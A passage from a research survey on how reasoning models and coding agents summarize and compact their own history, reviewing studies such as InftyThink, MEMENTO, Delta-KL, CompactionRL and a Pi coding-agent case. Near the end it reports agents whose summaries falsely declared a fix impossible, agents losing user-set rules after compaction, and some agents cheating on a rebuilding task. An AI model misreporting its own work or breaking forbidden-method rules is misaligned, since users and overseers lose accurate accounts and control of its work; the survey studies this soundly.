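An obvious control would be to insert a phrase that doesn't ask for a summary, such as "Next,". Wang and colleagues report no such comparison, either in the pilot or in training. When they tested ReSum with parts removed, accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 41.6% to 38.9% without branches at phrases the model wrote itself, and to 40.7% without branches at inserted phrases. None of these tests removed only the bonus, or kept the branches but started them with neutral words. The gain could therefore come partly from the branching itself.

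A control is especially important here because roughly half of the team's pool of about 90 phrases are about checking, reconsidering or starting again, including "wait", "hmm", "let me double-check" and "let me start over". The program drew inserted phrases at random from this pool and also used it to detect the model's own summaries, so a single "wait" could make a trace count as containing a summary. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also mixes summarizing with reconsidering in one of its phrases, "Wait, something seems off. Let's pause and consider what we know so far."

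A bare "Wait" can be enough to help a model recover. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented the same error to 14 models in two ways, as part of the user's message or as part of the model's own answer. None of them had special training in reasoning. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is its own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model has a blind spot of 50% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 40% of the time when the error is its own. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the model's own error reduced it by 89.3% on average, and "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words is a summary, so the second ReSum pilot may have measured much the same effect.

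Some evidence suggests, though, that ReSum does more than add pauses. Kou, Hou and colleagues found in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) that Qwen2.5-Math models almost never write "wait" before training, and that neither "wait" nor similar openers such as "hmm" became common after training with GRPO. Most of the phrases that ReSum detected in these models early in training were therefore probably closer to "putting it all together", and branches at the models' own phrases contributed most to the gain. However, the bonus could have taught the models to write "wait" later in training, and Wang and colleagues don't report which phrases became more frequent.

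A more complete experiment would cut each trace once and compare several additions.

| Added at the cut | What a difference from the row above would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (baseline) |
| "Next," | Any added words have an effect |
| "Wait," | Looking again has an effect |
| "In summary," after which the model writes its own summary | Summarizing does more than a pause |
| A finished, accurate summary | Being given the results differs from having to restate them |
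| The same summary with one result changed | The model uses that result |

The experiment would have to include both correct and incorrect traces. A model may also reject the changed result in the last row while the history is present, as GPT-OSS-20B often did with altered numbers.

### Summarizing, editing and expanding the reasoning

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, changed the content of summaries and included a control for the process of summarizing. They first compared Qwen3-32B with smaller Qwen3 models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using Llama-3.3-70B to describe how pairs of traces differed. For example, Qwen3-32B more often checked whether a method suited the problem, while the smaller models tended to evaluate the same information repeatedly.

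For each such habit, the team calculated how strongly it was associated with right answers:

odds ratio = (right ÷ wrong answers with the habit) / (right ÷ wrong answers without it)

For Qwen3-1.7B, checking solutions against the given options had an odds ratio of 2.78. This correlation doesn't show that such habits affect accuracy, because a hard question could lead a model both to repeat itself and to answer wrongly. To test for an effect, the team had to change the habits.

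Asking models to reason differently looked unpromising. Chen and colleagues told reasoning models to begin their thinking with "I am a large language model." Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so on more than half of the 198 questions, and only slightly more. The models failed similarly when told to begin with a sentence about verifying their understanding of the question. Wang and colleagues similarly found little benefit when they asked models without ReSum training to summarize their progress periodically. Average accuracy rose from 17.8% to 20.0% in one model and hardly changed in two others. Wang and colleagues suggest that untrained models don't recognize when a summary would be useful, but the models may also have ignored the request.

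Chen and colleagues therefore rewrote the reasoning by way of a summary:

1. The model summarizes its original reasoning, paragraph by paragraph, as a list of steps.
2. It edits the list under guidelines, adding steps that reflect habits with an odds ratio above 1 and removing those with a ratio below 1.
3. It expands the steps one at a time into full paragraphs. For each, it receives the question and the paragraphs it has already expanded.
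4. It answers the question with the expanded text in place of its original thinking.

The summary was needed partly because some traces were over 20,000 tokens long and the models could take in only 32,000, which left too little room to edit a trace directly.

Accuracy rose by 3.3% to 5.7% in Qwen3-0.6B, 4B and 8B, averaged over ten runs. As a control, the models also expanded their summaries without editing them, and the edited versions did significantly better. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy fell so much after summarizing that even the edited version did worse than the original reasoning, though better than the unedited one. Chen and colleagues suspect that this model follows instructions poorly.

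Summarizing and rewriting alone don't explain the gain, because the control went through both stages too. The benefit must have come from the editing. This is better evidence that content matters than anything in ReSum, where a summary phrase may only prompt the model to look again.

However, the editing stage also gave the model another chance to think about the question, and adding steps may have made the final reasoning longer. A further control could give the model guidelines of similar length that recommend habits unrelated to accuracy. The team derived its guidelines from GPQA traces and also tested them on GPQA, so the gains might be smaller on other questions.

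Step 3 also tells the model to follow the summary, so it is unsurprising that the later reasoning did. The experiment shows that a summary can direct reasoning when a model uses it as an outline, but a model that writes "in summary" unprompted has no such instruction. The model could also no longer see the original reasoning when it expanded the steps and gave its answer, so the edited list did not have to compete with that reasoning.

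## Summaries that replace the reasoning they describe

Chen and colleagues' models replaced their original reasoning only once, before they answered. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *InftyThink*, trained models to replace theirs with a summary repeatedly while solving a single problem:

1. The model reasons about the question for a while. In its training examples, each stretch was at most 4,000 tokens long.
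2. It writes a summary of its progress so far.
3. The system deletes the reasoning and restarts the model with only the question and the summary.
4. The model reasons further and writes a new summary, which replaces the old one. The loop ends when it writes an answer instead of a summary, or after ten rounds.

The purpose is mainly practical. Long reasoning is expensive, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and it can run into the limit on how much text the model can take in. But the loop also changes what can cause what. If Q is the question, later reasoning normally follows P(R | Q, H, S), and after the deletion it follows P(R | Q, S):

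```
Q ───► H ───► S ───► R ───► Y
│                    ▲
└────────────────────┘
```

The history H can now affect R only through S. But the question still affects both S and R, so S and R can agree even if S passed no information to R. In the pencil trace, suppose someone deletes line 1 and changes 912 to 921 in the summary. The trace then has no record of the right number, but the model could still get 912 by multiplying 38 by 24 again.

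Many systems also keep some recent text word for word, which gives earlier work a second way through.

### What can survive the deletion

Li's experiments suggested that a summary's cached keys and values can preserve conclusions from deleted reasoning. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Their models reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one, after which they can no longer attend to the block. But the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block, stay in the cache.

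With these keys and values in place, a version of Qwen3-8B solved 66.1% of AIME 2024 problems. When the team discarded them and had the model process the same summaries again without the blocks, it solved 50.8%. In another test, the team inserted a random five-digit number into one block. The summary's text had nothing to do with the number, but a probe on the summary's keys and values recovered 60% to 70% of the digits. The probe also recovered 26.7% from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone, compared with 10% by chance.

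The drop of 15 points probably overstates what a text-only summary loses. The team had trained this model with the cached values present, so it had learned to rely on them, and training did not require it to write everything down. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, also kept the cached values for each conclusion after removing the working that led to it. This cut the context by 85%, and performance on mathematics fell by 8.67%. According to Kontonis and colleagues, InftyThink and two of the methods below, InftyThink+ and Accordion-Thinking, rebuild the context from text alone. These methods are therefore better tests of how much a written summary can preserve.

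### Imitating prepared summaries

The simplest way to teach a model to summarize its reasoning is to train it on examples. InftyThink cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces into stretches, had Llama-3.3-70B summarize each one, and trained smaller models to reproduce both the reasoning and the summaries. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way scored 44.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 32.9% and 43.9% when trained on the uncut traces. It also wrote about 13% more text on average, so part of the gain may come from reasoning for longer.

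Training a model to imitate example summaries doesn't test whether a summary is useful to the model that continues from it. Llama-3.3-70B could see all the earlier stretches of reasoning when it wrote each example summary, whereas the trained model sees only the latest stretch and the previous summary. An example may therefore include a detail that the trained model could not know at that point. The reasoning that follows each summary has a similar flaw, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote it with the full history in view.

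In *Accordion-Thinking*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two modes after this kind of training, one that keeps all the reasoning ("Unfold") and one that deletes each stretch once the model has summarized it ("Fold"). Deletion lowered average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 48.5% to 45.7% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 47.5% to 42.6% in Qwen3-4B. When the team didn't set strict requirements for the content of the summaries in the examples, the models often learned to write vague ones such as "I calculated the result".

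Some of the loss comes from details that the summaries leave out. In *ZoomR*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to summarize each paragraph of its reasoning. The model averaged 54.8% on three tests with the full history and 43.9% with summaries alone. When it could also retrieve the original text of the paragraphs most relevant to the current step, it averaged 51.0%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

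### Rewarding the final answer

A second approach rewards a model for right answers and applies the reward to everything it wrote to reach them, including the summaries. When a summary omits something essential, the model tends to fail, so training makes such summaries less likely.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, added this stage to the InftyThink loop. All rounds of a trace share one reward. In one version it depends only on whether the answer is right, and in another it also favours fewer rounds:

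reward = correct × [1 − ((n − 1)/5)²]

Here n is the number of rounds, up to a maximum of five. The reward is 1 for a right answer in one round, 0.84 for a right answer in three, and 0 for a wrong answer. Training with the simpler reward raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 50.9%. The same kind of training without the loop raised the model's score from 26.7% to 38.8%.

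Accordion-Thinking shows that the reward helps with summaries mainly if the model has to depend on them during training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, history kept | History deleted | Qwen3-4B, history kept | History deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 48.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Reward, with history kept | 52.2% | 50.3% | 52.0% | 49.2% |
| Reward, with history deleted | – | 52.7% | – | 52.1% |

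Models trained with their history did worse when it was removed, but models trained without it matched the full-history results. The team calls this "lossless compression", but a model could lose information and still be as accurate, because it can work out a missing result again from the question and may not need everything it lost.

#### Coding agents

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that write software. When an agent nears its context limit, it summarizes its history and restarts with the summary and its last two turns. To separate the effect of practising with summaries from the effect of learning to write them, the team left the summary tokens out of the learning signal in one version of the training.

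| Model and training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, no further training | 50.5% | 13.5% |
| Trained, summaries left out | 54.5% | 12.4% |
| Trained, summaries included | 56.0% | 20.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, no further training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained, summaries left out | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Trained, summaries included | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, came without training the summaries, but almost all of the gain on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, depended on training them. The summaries became longer and more detailed when they were part of the learning signal, and shorter when they weren't.

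The paper also reports a more direct intervention, in which the team changed only the model that wrote the summaries. GLM-4.7-Flash was the agent in every case. It solved 55.5% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own, and 49.0% with those by Qwen3-30B-A3B. The team has since used the method in training GLM-5.2, a much larger model.

*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes similar training for Composer, a coding model from Cursor. When Composer's context reaches a set length, the software prompts it to summarize, and it continues from the summary along with information such as its plan and remaining tasks. Its summaries average about 1,000 tokens, while a carefully written prompt without this training produced summaries of more than 5,000. Cassano and Rush report that self-summaries halve the error caused by compaction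 on Cursor's internal test. In one task, getting the game Doom to run on a simulated processor, Composer worked for 170 turns and reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. The summary they print includes the state of the code, failed approaches, and what to investigate next.

A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether each summary was useful. If a trace has three summaries and the answer is right, all three get credit, even if one was useless and the model recovered from it. The method also needs problems with answers that a program can check. *MEMENTO* (2026), a different method of the same name, trains a model first by imitation and then with a reward. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions about whole books from 36.9% to 67.8%, but it also needs questions with known answers.

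### Preserving the model's next steps

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, score a summary by whether the model continues from it as it would have continued from the full history. They require that

P(R | Q, S) ≈ P(R | Q, H)

If the two were exactly equal, S would be a sufficient state, meaning it keeps everything in H that affects what the model does next. A real summary can only approximate this.

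The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a summary falls short:

D_KL[P(R | Q, H) ‖ P(R | Q, S)] = average of log P(R | Q, H) − log P(R | Q, S)

The average is over continuations that the model generates from the full history. Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the comparison reduces to one difference for each token rᵢ:

Δᵢ(S) = log P(rᵢ | Q, S, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁) − log P(rᵢ | Q, H, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

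A negative difference means that the token is less likely after the summary than after the full history. The average difference estimates the negative of the divergence per token, so a higher average means a better summary. The calculation does not require the right answer. The model generates one set of eight continuations, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and the training program uses that set to score every candidate summary. Cao and Xie call these continuations probes, but they are unrelated to the classifiers of that name.

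In practice the plain average has a flaw. The next few hundred tokens depend mostly on the last few lines, so simply copying the end of the history (the tail) scores very well, even though it loses everything earlier. Cao and Xie's reward, Delta-KL, therefore gives each position a weight equal to how badly the tail does there:

wᵢ = max(0, −Δᵢ(tail))

score = Σ wᵢ × min(Δᵢ(S), 0) / Σ wᵢ

The min stops a lucky gain at one token from hiding a loss at another. Here is an invented continuation with three tokens:

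| Token | Difference for the tail | Weight | Difference for the summary | Weight × summary's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The second token might be a number that appears early in the reasoning but not in the tail. The summary scores −0.25/2.1, or about −0.12, and the tail scores −4.01/2.1, or about −1.91.

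With only three tokens, the summary would also have the higher plain average. But suppose the continuation has another 97 tokens, which the tail predicts perfectly and the summary slightly less well, with a difference of −0.1 on each. The plain averages are then −0.021 for the tail and −0.105 for the summary, so copying the tail would score higher. The weighted scores don't change, because the added tokens all have a weight of zero.

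The program scores several summaries of the same reasoning this way and uses GRPO to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. It subtracts a penalty if a summary reaches its length limit. Training changes only the summarizer, not the model that does the reasoning, which Cao and Xie call the solver. When they use the summarizer, they cut the solver's reasoning every 4,096 tokens, keep the last 128 tokens and summarize the rest in at most 512. They call this procedure TruSuCo, for truncate, summarize, continue.

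A summary that met the requirement perfectly would also preserve any error in the history that the solver would not have noticed. The score also gives no credit for a fact that the solver needs only after the first 1,024 tokens. Although the score derives from an estimate of the divergence, the weights and the min mean that it is no longer one.

### Sixty-four multiplications

Cao and Xie first tested the idea on lists of 64 unrelated multiplications, such as 730 × 74. The solver, a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, had to answer them in order. For this test, they cut its reasoning every 2,048 tokens and gave it the question and at most 256 tokens to continue from. They ran each method 16 times on each of 24 lists.

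| What the solver continued from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its full reasoning, without cuts | 46.9% |
| The first 100 tokens and the last 156 | 70.7% |
| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| A trained summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A statement written by a fixed rule and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Without cuts, the solver got fewer than 5% of the last problems right, although they were no harder than the first. Copying the last 256 tokens added 27 points, so most of the improvement came from shortening the context. The untrained summaries did slightly worse than copying. The trained ones added another 8 points, which must come from their content, since the text was no longer than in the other methods.

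The content that mattered was mostly the record of how far the solver had got, since no multiplication depends on the result of an earlier one. The rule-written statement includes the range of completed problems (for example, "Done with Problems 1 to 12"), some recent answers, and the problem in progress. Of the trained summaries, 90.0% identified which problems were done, compared with 51.8% of the untrained ones.

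In one run, the untrained summarizer rewrote the multiplication in progress so that it looked like a separate, complete problem. The solver answered that problem and stopped, as if it had finished the whole task. With untrained summaries, 8.6% of runs ended this way, compared with 1.0% with trained ones. A summary's description of progress can therefore determine whether a model continues, at least when the model has no other record of its work.

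### Shorter context or better content

The benefits were smaller and less consistent on ordinary benchmarks. The table gives accuracy when the solver could write up to 32,000 tokens. The puzzles are Zebra (logic problems), Sokoban (pushing boxes to set positions) and Futoshiki (filling a number grid).

| Problems | Solver | No cuts | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
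| 220 maths problems | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16.1% | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| 220 maths problems | Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Zebra | Qwen3-4B | 48.1% | 51.5% | 54.6% |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| Futoshiki | Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 34.2% | 46.1% |

On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, untrained summaries gave three-quarters of the gain. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, training the summarizer no longer gave an advantage on mathematics, perhaps because the solver had enough tokens to rework what the untrained summaries left out. On Sokoban and Futoshiki, untrained summaries were worse than leaving the context uncut, and training made up the loss. So for these puzzles, the content of the summaries determined whether shortening the context helped or hurt.

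Accuracy on three years of AIME problems was 55.3% with an untrained summarizer and 59.3% with one that Cao and Xie trained with the full reward. When they trained a summarizer with only the length penalty, accuracy was 48.1%, so brevity does not explain the improvement.

Accordion-Thinking compares two ways of training models to keep reasoning after their earlier reasoning is deleted. Some models continue from a summary, while others use Delethink, which keeps part of the recent reasoning word for word. The Delethink models averaged 52.3% and 51.5%, against 52.7% and 52.1% for those with summaries. For mathematics of this kind, learning to work from a short context may matter more than whether that context is a summary. Delethink did worse on Sokoban in Cao and Xie's tests (35.7%). In the runs they inspected, the text it kept often omitted which way the coordinates ran and where the boxes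 had to go, which the solver had established early on.

Even trained summaries fall far short of reproducing the effect of the full history. Cao and Xie compared what the solver wrote after a summary with what it wrote after the full history. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, the overlap was 0.211 for trained summaries and 0.184 for untrained ones, while a second run from the full history had an overlap of 0.543. Yet accuracy was higher with the summaries than when the history was left uncut. A model can evidently continue quite differently and still reach the right answer, so a summary doesn't have to preserve everything to be useful.

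A wrong summary can also do lasting harm. Cao and Xie tested Reasoning Cache, a method in which the solver makes several complete attempts at a problem and passes a written note from each to the next. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, the later attempts raised accuracy from 42.9% to 52.2%. On Futoshiki, however, the solver sometimes wrongly concluded that a puzzle had no solution, and the notes carried this conclusion into later attempts. Stopping at the first complete answer would have given 49.9% accuracy instead of about 41%. Coding agents face a similar risk when a summary drops a rule or a decision.

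### What self-authorship adds

In Delta-KL, a separate model writes the summaries, so they are not strictly self-summaries. But the solver receives them as if they were its own thoughts. They appear inside its unfinished reasoning, and in the multiplication test, the instructions told the summarizer to write in the first person, with words like "Hmm" and "Wait". A summary can therefore direct a model's reasoning even when another model wrote it.

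Nor does a model seem to have a built-in advantage as its own summarizer. GLM-4.7-Flash did better with another model's summaries than with its own. In InftyThink+, the team replaced the model's summaries with ones by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both before and after training with the reward:

| Stage | Summaries by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | The model itself | 29.5% | 27.9% | 71.6% |
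| After imitation | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.4% | 28.8% | 73.8% |
| After reward training | The model itself | 50.9% | 35.8% | 85.9% |
| After reward training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.4% | 33.6% | 84.6% |

After imitation, the outside summaries were slightly better on all three tests, but after the reward training, the model's own were slightly better on all three.

The team concludes that the model learned to write summaries suited to its own later reasoning. But the training may have made it a better summarizer, whose summaries would help any model. The team gave the trained model's summaries to the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which benefited less from them than the trained model did. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because the original model was worse at mathematics anyway and had never learned to continue from summaries.

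A fairer test would train two copies of the same model separately, with the same reward, and exchange their summaries. If each copy did as well with the other's summaries as with its own, the benefit would come from good summarizing. If each did better with its own, the writer and the reader would have adapted to each other, perhaps with the writer leaving out information that the reader can fill in. That adaptation would also make the summaries harder for people to interpret, since the model would get more from them than is written there.

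A model that summarizes its own work might also draw on activations that another model can't access, such as an unwritten doubt about a step, but none of these experiments tests for that. Composer's summary of the Doom task reads like a handover to someone else. It lists what is still broken and what remains "to do for the next assistant", although Composer itself was the next assistant.

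## A coding agent that lost its decision when its history was summarized

A coding agent works in a loop. The software around the model sends it the conversation so far, and the model outputs a tool call, such as reading a file or running a test. The software adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. One user request can set off dozens of these steps, so the history may approach the model's context limit. The software then compacts the history, usually into a summary that the model writes.

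*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how common agents compact their history. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI rely on summaries alone, while Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode also shorten or delete old tool outputs. Each new summary builds on the previous one, because going back to the full history every time would be slow and expensive. With 800,000 tokens of history, writing a fresh 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes. *TraceLab* (2026) found that 9.7% of coding sessions had at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7. The share of sessions with a compaction was 18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude.

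Researchers have mostly judged compaction by which facts survive or whether the agent still completes its task. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) asked instead whether an agent continues in the direction it had already chosen.

### The decision and its loss

Their example comes from a session in Pi, an open-source program for running coding agents. The agent was Qwen3.8-27B, and another model, Claude Sonnet, played the user. The user complained that text copied from Pi with the mouse came out with stray line breaks, trailing spaces and extra indentation, and asked for an extension that would fix at least one case.

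While studying Pi's code, the agent worked out that an extension can get access to the object that runs the whole interface by adding an invisible item to the screen. The extension could then use that object to replace Pi's copy function with one that cleans the text first. The agent decided to do this but stated the decision only in its reasoning.

The first compaction happened before the agent had written any of the extension. The agent then concluded that an extension could not intercept copying, built a workaround, and told the user, "The mouse-selection copy has no hook." When the user objected, the agent found the method again.

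### Restarting the session from one point

Woolford and Suzuki saved the session and the agent's files just before the compaction, then restarted from this snapshot many times with different compaction methods. Since every run started with the same history, any difference between methods has to come from what each one left in place of that history or let the agent look up later.

They compared Pi's default summary with two methods that shorten the history by fixed rules: Woolford's own transparent-compact-pi (TC) and pi-vcc, a popular extension.

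| | TC | pi-vcc | Pi default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's visible text | All of it, word for word and in order | Only the most recent stretch | Restated in a summary by the model |
| Tool calls | A short entry for every call | One line each, recent stretch only | Restated in the summary |
| Agent's reasoning | Removed | Removed | Hidden from the model when it summarizes |
| Guidance about the gap | What kinds of content are missing, which statements to check, and how to recover more | A recall tool, with no list of what is missing | Only a notice that a summary has replaced the history |
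| What the agent can look up | The full session, including reasoning | Earlier entries, without reasoning | Nothing |

A run counted as keeping its direction if the agent's code intercepted Pi's own copying, so that an ordinary mouse selection gave clean text. A separate command for clean copying didn't count, even if it worked well. The check used the code that the agent had committed when its turn ended or 90 minutes had passed.

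The team registered this definition, their hypotheses and their statistical tests before seeing any results. They wrote more detailed scoring rules after registering, but before recording the first run. For each comparison, three separate instances of Claude Opus scored the runs in shuffled order. These scorers saw only the code and the agent's final message, with any words that might reveal the method blacked out. They agreed on every run.

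| Compaction method | Model | Kept the direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen3.8-27B | 15 of 15 |
| TC | Qwen3.8-27B | 24 of 35 (69%) |
| TC without guidance | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| TC without recoverable reasoning | Qwen3.8-27B | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Pi default | Qwen3.8-27B | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| pi-vcc | Qwen3.8-27B | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| TC without recoverable reasoning | GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 of 20 (70%) |
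| Pi default | GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 of 20 |

Without compaction, the agent kept its direction in every run, which suggests that compaction caused the changes in the other runs. The runs without compaction needed a slightly different setup to hold the longer history, but this is unlikely to explain the result, since TC kept the direction in 7 of 10 runs on the same setup, about the same as before.

TC did better than both alternatives by a margin that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003 against pi-vcc and 0.005 against the default). Without guidance, the number of runs in which TC kept the direction fell from 24 to 20, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.18), and 35 runs were enough to detect only a large effect. TC without recoverable reasoning still did better than the two alternatives combined, which kept the direction in 25 of 70 runs (p = 0.006). So TC's advantage doesn't depend on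 the agent being able to look up its reasoning, but the experiment doesn't measure how much that ability adds.

### Two carriers of a decision

Woolford and Suzuki propose that a decision can survive compaction in two ways. One is through an explicit statement of the decision, which in this case was in the reasoning. With the full version of TC, the agent could use a tool to search the old session, and in six runs the search returned the plan. In five of those runs, the agent searched early, adopted the plan and kept its direction. In the sixth, it searched much later, after it had settled on something else.

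The other carrier is what the agent visibly said and did because of the decision. In the step where it first thought of the method, the agent announced that it would check how extensions are connected to the interface object, and searched the code for the connection. TC preserved the announcement word for word, along with short entries for the searches. Of the 70 runs without recoverable reasoning, 28 quoted or paraphrased the announcement after compaction, and 21 of those (75%) kept the direction, compared with 19 of the other 42 (45%). But an agent already leaning towards the method may have been more likely both to repeat the announcement and to build the fix, so this comparison can't rule out a common cause.

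Of the 101 runs that lost the direction, 65 did so when the agent came to believe that an extension couldn't intercept copying. The uncompacted agent raised similar doubts in 6 of its 15 runs but resolved them each time. After compaction, the agent could easily arrive at the doubt again from Pi's code, but it no longer had the reasoning that had resolved it.

In nearly all the successful runs, the agent read Pi's copying code again and worked out the method a second time. It kept its direction in 65 of 76 runs (86%) when it had mentioned the method before rereading the code, compared with 38 of 86 (44%) when it had not. After reading the same lines, the agent concluded in some runs that the copy function was out of reach and in others that it could replace it. What the agent expected to find probably affected how it interpreted the code, although the team did not assign these expectations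 at random.

The guidance had a clearer effect on what the agent looked up than on the final outcome. The agent asked about the design or earlier decisions in 8 of 37 lookups with the guidance and in none of 37 without it, although the same tool could still have returned the plan. In Nelson and Narens's terms, information about the gap in its memory changed how the agent controlled its search.

### When the summary closed the question

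Pi's default summarizer could not have reported the decision, because Pi hides the reasoning from it. But in 26 of 35 Qwen runs, the model also stated flatly in its summary that an extension couldn't intercept copying, the opposite of what it had concluded earlier. The agent then often treated this claim as its own finding, writing in one run that it had "confirmed earlier" that this was impossible. In 12 runs, the agent doubted and checked a claim in the summary, but the claim was almost always about trailing spaces.

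It isn't clear whether these false statements caused the failures. Woolford and Suzuki found no clear link between how negative a summary was and whether the run kept its direction, and several runs overturned a strongly negative summary. But nearly all the summaries were negative, so there was little to compare. The absence of the plan may have been the main cause.

The results with GPT-6.1 Terra, a model from OpenAI, were more extreme. All 20 of its summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to make the fix, and 16 concluded that there was no supported hook. None of these runs kept the direction. Terra was evidently able to continue from the same history, since it did so in 14 of 20 runs with TC. Its summaries may have made the task look like a question already answered rather than a fix in progress. Cao and Xie's solver also stopped early after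 some misleading summaries. But Terra's reasoning is hidden, so nobody can see how it used the summaries. It was also summarizing Qwen's work, so these were not strictly self-summaries.

### Limits of a single session

These results all come from one session, and Woolford designed the method that did best. pi-vcc had already lost the decision in this session, and a session in which TC had failed might produce a different ranking. Woolford and Suzuki looked for similar cases and found only a handful, all less clear-cut. The timing also made the decision unusually easy to lose, because the agent had not yet told the user about it or written any code.

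All the blind scorers were language models. As a check, the team had four other models score the same material. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B agreed with the original scores on at least 301 of 305 items. GPT-6 Luna agreed on only 237, mainly because it failed to find the code in many runs. The outcome depends on what the code does, so scoring it takes less judgment than rating quality would.

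TC's advantage may be larger or smaller with other models or tasks. In an earlier study by Woolford, TC's lead over Pi's default in preserving facts and commitments shrank with GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model. But with Terra, the gap in keeping the direction was larger than with Qwen.

### Why files on disk hide the loss

A summarizer has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues model this as a message between two people. Alice has the history and sends Bob a message of limited length. Bob then has to answer a question Alice has not seen, using only the message. They prove that the shortest summary that can answer a set of questions within a given error is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do so. Known limits on messages therefore apply to summaries.

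Suppose an agent has found that a project uses N software packages out of U that exist, and may later have to say whether any particular one is among them. To be right every time, its summary needs at least

log₂(number of ways to choose N packages from U) ≥ N × log₂(U / N) bits

For 100 packages out of a million, the right-hand side is about 1,330 bits, while listing them takes about 2,000 bits. Even a good summary can't shorten such information much.

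Tirmazi and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 compact a list of 15,000 web addresses, after telling it that it would later be asked only whether a given address was on the list. Working from its summary, it answered 50% to 56% of the questions wrongly, no better than guessing. With the full list still in its context, it got only 2% wrong. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would have got about a third wrong if it were the same size as the summary. An arbitrary list is an extreme test, though, because most of a coding session is more predictable.

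The limit also applies only if the answer has to come from the summary. A coding agent can usually reread its files, which may be why compaction often does little harm to benchmark scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and improving small language models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted their history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex was less robust, scoring 0.38 on research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The study covers only a few tasks from each benchmark, so it could have missed small effects.

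The copying case shows that files don't record everything. When Salle and colleagues removed older reasoning before the model wrote its summary, GPT-5.4's score on research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not get worse, so how much an agent loses when its reasoning is removed seems to depend on the model.

### Rules that exist only in the conversation

Rules about how to work are even less likely to be on disk. In the program-rebuilding task, the first message forbade copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting anything that was not an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the models were told to include constraints. Once a summary leaves out a rule, later summaries have nothing to restore it from. The average probably also rose partly because of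 which models reached a tenth compaction, since the two OpenAI models compacted more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and omitted more rules from the start. Across all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.51.

An agent could finish the program and get a good score without any of these rules in its context. Some agents did cheat, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why.

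Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The next summary preserved 81% of the users' 269 instructions. It lost 6% of those describing a feature to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets a feature may see it in the code, but the code doesn't show that the user wanted to review each stage before the next one began.

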